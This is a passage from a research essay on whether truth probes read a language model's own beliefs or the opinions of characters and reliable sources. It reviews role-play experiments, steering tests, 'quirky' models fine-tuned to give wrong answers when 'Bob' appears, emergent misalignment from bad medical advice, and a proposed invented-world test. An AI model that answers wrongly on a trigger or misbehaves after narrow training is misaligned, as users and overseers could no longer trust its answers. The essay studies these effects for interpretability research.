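One possible explanation is that the model processes the question "Did you lie?" as addressed to the character. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round would be lying. Nora's case may be too mild to produce this effect, because her prompt mentions only one odd belief about arithmetic and leaves her free to contradict it. If so, a probe that passes the test on a character's belief can still track the character's beliefs when the role-play is more involved.

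The scores also vary widely between models. On the test with Nora, the plain truth probe scored 0.621 on Llama, 0.906 on Gemma 3 and 0.001 on Gemma 4. The same training statements can evidently pick out different features in different models, so a probe that passes on one model needs testing again on another.

### Whether playing a historical figure moves the truth probe

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black asked whether playing a character changes a truth probe's output on statements the researchers supplied, rather than on the character's own answers.

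The experiment used fifteen characters: ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as Darwin's belief that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. It also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A readout of truth should rate both sets the same, while a readout of the active speaker's opinion should rate the first set higher.

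Sturgeon and colleagues made models play the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt that describes the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never name the character.
- Fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains the model to prefer the character's replies to its own, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

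They also tested models with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on narrow harmful data (here, bad medical advice) had made the models behave badly on unrelated subjects.

The role-play mostly worked. When asked who it was, Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character 100% of the time with the system prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning, and 50.4% with 32 biographical facts.

Prompting and fine-tuning lowered the truth probe's scores for every kind of statement, including plain truths, so the raw scores say little. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the two sets of falsehoods instead:

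gap = change for falsehoods the character believed − change for matched falsehoods

In the probe's raw units, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for the biographical facts, 0.93 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for character training. The active speaker's beliefs therefore do affect the probe, but the effect was small compared with the difference between truth and falsehood. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. When the model spoke as Darwin, the probe still mostly marked his belief in the aether as false.

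Two behavioral tests gave similar results. The experimenters wrote one of the false beliefs as the model's own statement, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on the belief. The table gives the results for Llama. The shift for character training is measured relative to matched falsehoods and depends on the layer. For emergent misalignment, the shift covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the behavioral rates cover a wider range of false claims.

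| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 to 0.20 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim without dropping the character. Their rate of defending a claim was 64.9% for truths that the character's era accepted and 14.2% for the era's false beliefs. More thorough training changed both the probe's readings and the models' behavior, which suggests that a model's default view can change and that the probe can partly track the change. However, Open Character Training also rotated the truth direction. In the later of the two layers, the shift was 0.20 with a retrained probe but 0.04 with the original one, although further checks suggested that much of this difference came from how the probe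 was calibrated.

The behavioral test results also have other possible explanations. Telling a model that many experts disagree encourages it to defer to a reliable source, so a model that backs down may be giving the answer it predicts experts would give. The misaligned models also defended false claims of every kind, including harmless ones, which Sturgeon and colleagues interpret as general stubbornness.

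They did find a link between the probe and behavior for individual statements. The fine-tuned models defended about 7% of statements with probe scores one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. In another check on Llama, 32 encyclopedia facts about unrelated subjects produced a gap of 0.33, compared with 0.67 for facts about other characters and 0.88 for facts about the right one. Some of the gap may therefore be unrelated to the character, just as irrelevant premises moved Schouten and colleagues' probes. Neither analysis is strong evidence, because both used layer 30, where the original probe did no better than chance at telling true from false statements in chat format.

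The probe for what an era believed separated falsehoods that the era had believed from other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction is nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). The truth probe did not give higher scores to falsehoods that the era had believed. Its average score was −1.10 for those falsehoods and −0.97 for the others, compared with 0.41 for truths that the era accepted.

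It is less certain that the other probe detects what an era believed. The believed set contains well-known outdated theories, while many of the matched falsehoods are made up, so the probe may only be distinguishing familiar errors from unfamiliar ones.

### Why a reliable-source simulator would pass

These experiments separate the assistant's default belief from likelihood and from a character's belief, which are two of the rivals described earlier. They separate it much less well from the opinions of people outside the conversation. The table shows the AUROC that a perfect readout of each kind should get on von Klinski and colleagues' tests.

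| Test | Default belief | Reliable source | Character's belief | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers under a character prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 | Near 0 |
| Quiz that rewards wrong answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nora's arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unclear |
| Answers in brackets | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unclear |

The columns for default belief and the reliable source are identical because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the assistant agrees with established fact. The most common opinion is also correct on nearly all of them, since most people today know that the Earth is round and that bleeding does not strengthen a patient with a fever. The new probe's score of 0.976 is therefore good evidence that it does not track the flat-earther's beliefs, but it would score just as well if it tracked the facts in an encyclopedia rather than the assistant's beliefs.

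Keeping the discarded questions, which the assistant gets wrong and a real encyclopedia gets right, would probably not have helped much. A reliable-source simulator inside the model can only use the model's idea of what the encyclopedia says. A model that believes people use only 10% of their brains probably also expects the encyclopedia to say so, so both readouts would give the same wrong answer. The readouts would differ only on mistakes that the model does not expect the encyclopedia to share.

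The historical statements have the same limitation. Modern reference works reject the aether, so a probe for present-day expert opinion would mark the claim that it exists as false whichever character the model was playing. If the direction for past beliefs does represent opinion, a model may also have a separate direction for the opinion of today's experts. To find it the same way, researchers would need a set of falsehoods that today's experts believe. They can compile such a set for Darwin's time because those errors have since been discovered, but they can't yet tell which of today's expert beliefs are false.

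### Why steering does not settle the question

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers steer the model, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two Spanish translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one from the probe's point of view. They then calculated:

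effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged separately over false statements with steering, false statements without it, and true statements without it. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing. An effect of 1 means steering made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labeled true statements without steering. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements.

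The table gives the effects for probes that use the difference between two averages.

| Training data for the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

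The bottom row shows the likelihood direction, which comes from the texts that make no factual claims. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it was far more effective than the direction from number comparisons at making the model treat false translations as true, even though it classifies truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because likelihood and truth coincide so closely on these translations, but they leave the question open. Either way, a direction can strongly affect a model's verdicts without being its representation of truth.

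A model that continues the text "This statement is:" is predicting a label, and people label statements according to what they believe, so human opinion can also affect the model's answer. Suppose a model's log odds for "TRUE" are 2m + 3h, where m is 1 if the model believes the statement and −1 if not, and h is 1 if experts accept it and −1 if not. For a falsehood that both reject, the log odds are −5. Steering only the model's belief raises them to −1, and the model still answers "FALSE". Steering only the expert opinion raises them to 1, and the model answers "TRUE". A researcher who compared these effects would conclude that the direction for expert opinion was the better truth direction.

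Zhu and colleagues' steering experiment, described earlier, already provides an example of a direction that involves a character's belief and affects the model's answers.

In a more demanding test, Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise along a probe's direction and used the same direction to measure how probable the conclusion was according to the model. Shifting the premises toward "false" lowered the probability of conclusions they supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of conclusions they contradicted. The direction therefore has some effect on the model's inferences, as well as on which label it prints.

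But a model that predicts an expert's writing also has to reason from the expert's beliefs. If the expert thinks New York is in the northern hemisphere, the model should expect the expert to say that New York's shortest day is in December. Moving the premise along a direction for expert opinion would change the conclusion just as moving it along a direction for the model's own belief would.

Steering can distinguish the two features only through outputs that depend on only one of them, such as the forecasts for patients and for guidelines in the two-medicine test proposed earlier. Labels such as "TRUE" and "FALSE" cannot distinguish them, because both features help to predict those labels.

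## Questions on which the model knows more than its human sources

To separate a model's belief from a reliable source's opinion, researchers need questions that the model can answer and its best human sources cannot. The two medicines and the new protein are invented examples. A real case has to meet four conditions:

- Researchers can check the answer without relying on the model or its sources. Otherwise, when a readout contradicts the experts, nobody can tell whether it has found something the model knows or is simply wrong.
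- Human sources are wrong or silent. It is better if they are wrong, because the two readings then predict opposite verdicts.
- Something other than the readout under test shows that the model has the information. If the model is as ignorant as its sources, both readings predict the same verdict.
- The training text doesn't state the answer. If even one obscure article does, its author is a human source who was right, and the readout could be reporting that author's opinion.

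It is hard to test a readout on questions that the model can answer and its human sources cannot, because anyone who checks the answer becomes a human source who knows it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues say they did not test questions that defeat human experts because they would have had no correct answers to measure progress against. Researchers could instead use questions whose answers people found only after the model's training ended. They could also train a model on text about an invented world and leave some of that world's facts out of the text.

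### Guessing a blogger's gender

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, studied a task on which language models do much better than people. The model is given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the man's. The bloggers reported their own gender, so the right answers are on record. Five annotators hired online were right about 60% of the time on 100 test examples. The model reached about 80% with a method that uses no labels.

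The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), chooses labels for a whole set of examples together. It looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, such as two posts and the claim that a man wrote the first one, and yᵢ is its label, "True" or "False". P is the probability from a language model not trained as a chatbot, and α is a weight between 20 and 50. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. But labels are also easy to predict if they are all "True". Counting contradictions discourages labeling everything "True", because "A man wrote A and a woman wrote B" and "A woman wrote A and a man wrote B" can't both be true.

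Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, it picks an example, assigns it the most probable label given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then use the finished labels to prompt or fine-tune the model.

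With these labels, the model picked the right post 79.7% of the time, compared with 80.5% with the correct labels. ICM also did much better than CCS on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions (90.9% versus 63.0%). That result is evidence that the readout doesn't just report common opinion, but a good encyclopedia would also contain the right answers.

The blog task meets two of the four conditions. The bloggers' own reports provide the check, and the score with correct labels is separate evidence that the model can connect writing to gender. But there were better human sources than the five annotators. The bloggers know the answer, and the posts come from a 2006 study of how age and gender affect blogging, so researchers had described such patterns in print long before.

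Many people who write online mention a husband, a wife or their own name alongside the topics and phrases they favor. A next-token predictor can therefore learn from its training text how those topics and phrases relate to gender, even if the text never states a particular blogger's gender. The 80% score rules out a readout that simulates the annotators, but a model that predicted what each blogger would say about themselves could score just as well.

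Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the models had seen their test data, because they had no access to the training text of Meta's Llama models. They point out that Llama did little better than chance on their other benchmarks when given no examples, which suggests it had not memorized them. The model could do the blog task without having seen these particular posts, though, because other people's posts contain the same cues.

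ICM also has no built-in preference for truth over expert opinion. It finds a concept that is already prominent in the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing because the model did not judge poems that way. If experts are wrong about something, their opinion may be more prominent in the model than the truth, and labels that follow their opinion are just as predictable from one another. Canavan and colleagues found that political leaning misled bootstrapped prompting in this way. That method uses less compute than ICM and produces similarly accurate labels.

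### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues created models that demonstrably know the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt but makes a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. One such mistake is accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high, and another is saying that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern one.

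In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's errors and Alice's knowledge each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own contexts, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which averaged 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79 and recovered about 75% of the gap. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

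Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while those on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer. CCS recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Adding unlabeled questions can therefore make the probe worse, which is a risk for Burns's proposal to add questions beyond human knowledge to the CCS training set.

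The quirky models meet the conditions that the answer can be checked and that the model can be shown to know it, since the model answers correctly as Alice. But the trained-in error makes only Bob's answers wrong. Human sources know which hemisphere a city is in, and the original training text includes that information, so a probe that tracked a geography textbook would recover the whole gap. Like the later tests with flat-earthers and wizards, this test can separate what the model knows from what a character says, but not from what a reliable source says.

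*MechELK* (2026) still uses quirky models as a benchmark for latent knowledge, along with TruthfulQA, where people know the answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second personality inside the model to reveal what the model knows. That personality's answers would need the same kind of test, because it could also be reporting what a reliable source would say.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) came closer to meeting the condition about training text. Its model hints at a secret word, like the models that Karvonen and colleagues' reader examined, and the word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. The model must have inferred it from descriptions. Both questioning the model and examining its internals revealed the word. But a person who read the descriptions could probably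 guess it too, so a readout would give the same word whether it reported the model's knowledge or that person's opinion.

### New answers to open mathematical problems

Mathematics has questions that no human has answered. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could search a collection of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

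OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 in total, many of them through a single release of proofs from OpenAI, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The latest published knowledge cutoff among the models tested was June 2026, before any of the problems had been solved, so no model could have copied a solution.

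Two of Astra's results also contradicted what the people who posed the problems expected. One problem concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős, who said this was perhaps his first serious problem, conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction. Erdős and two colleagues also suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph always exists, but Astra found that it sometimes does not.

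These results are much better evidence of knowledge beyond human sources than the blog task. They meet the conditions about human sources and training text, although a new proof may still combine published ideas. The check is also unusually strong, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that the benchmark's builders had an AI write. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that errors might remain and said it was seeking further expert review.

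But a proof shows only that the model has the answer by the end of its search. In the official run, Astra took 15 hours to find one of the two proofs and 16 hours to find the other. It disproved Erdős's conjecture about totals in two of four attempts, and the faster of those two took 27 hours. Before the search, it may have had no belief about the conjecture, or the same belief as Erdős. After the search, the proof is in the model's context, and any competent mathematician who read it would accept it. A readout of a reliable source's opinion would then agree with a readout of the model's belief.

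The benchmark also accepts either a proof or a disproof. A model trained with rewards for answers that pass a check can try both and submit whichever works, without first believing the conjecture true or false. Astra disproved the graph conjecture in all six attempts, apparently using three different arguments. It may have leaned towards a disproof from the start, or its search may reliably find one. Adamczewski and Bloom scored only the submitted proofs, so we can't tell which from their results.

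Researchers could look for an earlier belief by taking an open model whose training ended before August 2026 and probing its activations on each conjecture before it starts working on a proof. However, they would need other evidence that the model already had the answer, and few cases would be informative. Three of Astra's five results proved conjectures as stated, so a probe for expert opinion that marked the conjectures as true would also be right about them. Only the two surprises would count against such a probe, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

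### A world in which every speaker is wrong

Researchers can create as many cases as they want by inventing a world. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built much of what such a test needs. They took a large network of facts about people, countries and occupations and replaced the names with fictional ones. They then generated paragraphs about this world from simulated experts, each with a recorded set of true and false beliefs. Finally, they trained small language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts.

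When the experts' errors were independent, the model did far better than any of them. After training on 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, it completed over 80% correctly. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar result in chess, where a model trained on game transcripts could sometimes outperform every player in the data. But when errors are independent, the right answer is usually also the most common one in the text, so a readout of common opinion would find it too. Telling the model's belief from common opinion requires speakers who share their errors.

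In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each question required facts from two experts' subjects, so no single expert could answer it. One expert might know a composer's country of birth, and another that country's currency. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from which names and relations occur together. It got over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step. However, the experts gave no answers to these questions rather than wrong ones, and the researchers scored only the model's answers, not its activations.

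The following design makes the speakers wrong and adds a probe. Imagine a world with 10,000 foods, half of them harmful, and a computer program that records which are which. Among 8,000 of the foods, the harmful ones make people ill within an hour, so everyone knows which are safe. Among the other 2,000, the slow foods, the harmful ones take a month to act, and nobody has connected them to the illness. The public thinks the red slow foods are harmful. The Academy, whose encyclopedia is right about everything else, thinks the bitter ones are. If color, taste and harm are unrelated, there are 500 slow foods, a quarter of the total, on which the public and the Academy are both wrong.

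The training text consists of guidebooks, conversations and encyclopedia entries in which people say which foods are harmful, and diaries in which they record, without comment, what they ate and when they were ill. The chance of illness a month after eating a slow food is 40% if the food is harmful and 10% if it is safe. With 50 diary records for each slow food, we would expect 20 illnesses for a harmful one and 5 for a safe one. An ideal statistician would misclassify less than 1% of these foods, but no single diarist has enough records to notice the pattern.

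Knowing which slow foods are harmful also helps a next-token predictor. With H as the entropy function from Ravfogel and colleagues' small model, it saves this much per diary record:

H(0.25) − ½ [H(0.1) + H(0.4)] ≈ 0.09 bits

The quick foods give the word "harmful" its meaning. Without them, it might just mean "red" or "bitter" in this world, and a probe that followed opinion would arguably be right. Including them makes the word correspond to illness for 8,000 foods, so the speakers are mistaken about some of the rest.

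Researchers would first check that the model has the information by giving it new diaries that end a month after someone eats a slow food and measuring the probability it assigns to illness. They would keep only the foods where this probability falls on the correct side of 25%. They would then train a probe on statements about quick foods, where every opinion matches the truth, and test it on statements about the slow foods they kept. The table shows the AUROC that a perfect readout of each kind would get.

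| What the readout reports | Quick foods | Slow foods, public and Academy wrong | Slow foods, only the Academy right | Slow foods, only the public right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reliable source (the Academy) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A readout of the active speaker's opinion would match the public's view when a layperson makes the statement and the Academy's view when the encyclopedia makes it. A readout of likelihood would show the same pattern, so to tell the two apart, the training text also needs a prankster who says the opposite of what he believes. He must lie only about quick foods, because lies about the 500 foods that everyone misjudges would put the correct answers into the training text.

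A real probe might score around 0.5 on the 500 foods. To find out why, researchers could train a second probe on the correct labels for some of the foods and test it on the others. If it did well, the activations would contain the information and the original probe would have missed it. If it did badly, the model might use the pattern in diaries without connecting it to the sentence "This food is harmful". Burns raised a similar worry about MuZero. Researchers could also run the steering test proposed for the two medicines, with diaries in place of patient records and guidebooks in place of guidelines.

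### How far a result would carry over

A score near 1 on the 500 foods would show that a next-token predictor can represent a truth that none of its sources believed, and that a probe trained only on uncontroversial statements can find it. It would not show that this happens in a large model trained on real text, because here the researchers set the proportions of evidence and opinion in the text. Repeating the experiment with different proportions would therefore be more useful. If the probe switched from truth to opinion once opinions outnumbered diary records by ten to one, for example, that would be worrying for subjects on which people write many opinions and keep few records.

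A low score would be less informative, because a small model might be unable to combine the evidence. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2 could arrive at the concept of zero without seeing examples of it. None could, even after training on ordinary language, although they improved a lot with tens or hundreds of examples. The check on diary forecasts would show whether the model had failed to learn which foods are harmful, but not whether a larger model would connect this knowledge to sentences about harm.

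Researchers could fine-tune a large model on the invented text instead. The tested model would then be more like the ones people use, but it would have already learned a lot about food, academies and fiction. It might recognize a story in which the experts are wrong, and so predict the truth as the view of an unusually perceptive character or narrator. Comparing it with a model trained from scratch on the invented text would help show how much this prior learning affects the result.

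Models trained only on old text are a more natural test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. People have since corrected many errors in those sources, so the model's answers are easy to check. But the model often seems to know no more than its sources did. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

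Modern text can also slip into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model recalls an event from after its cutoff date, its training data probably includes later text. A correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a modern account of it.

Famous scientific errors would make poor test questions for these models. Most geologists in 1930 rejected continental drift, for example, but Alfred Wegener had already argued for it in print, so a model that treated it as true could be reporting his opinion. A better question would be about a pattern in old records that nobody noticed at the time but later research confirmed, such as a link between a trade and a disease in a town's death registers. If the model's forecasts of new register entries depended on the link, researchers could probe whether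 it treated "This trade causes that disease" as true, even though every doctor in its training text would have called it false.
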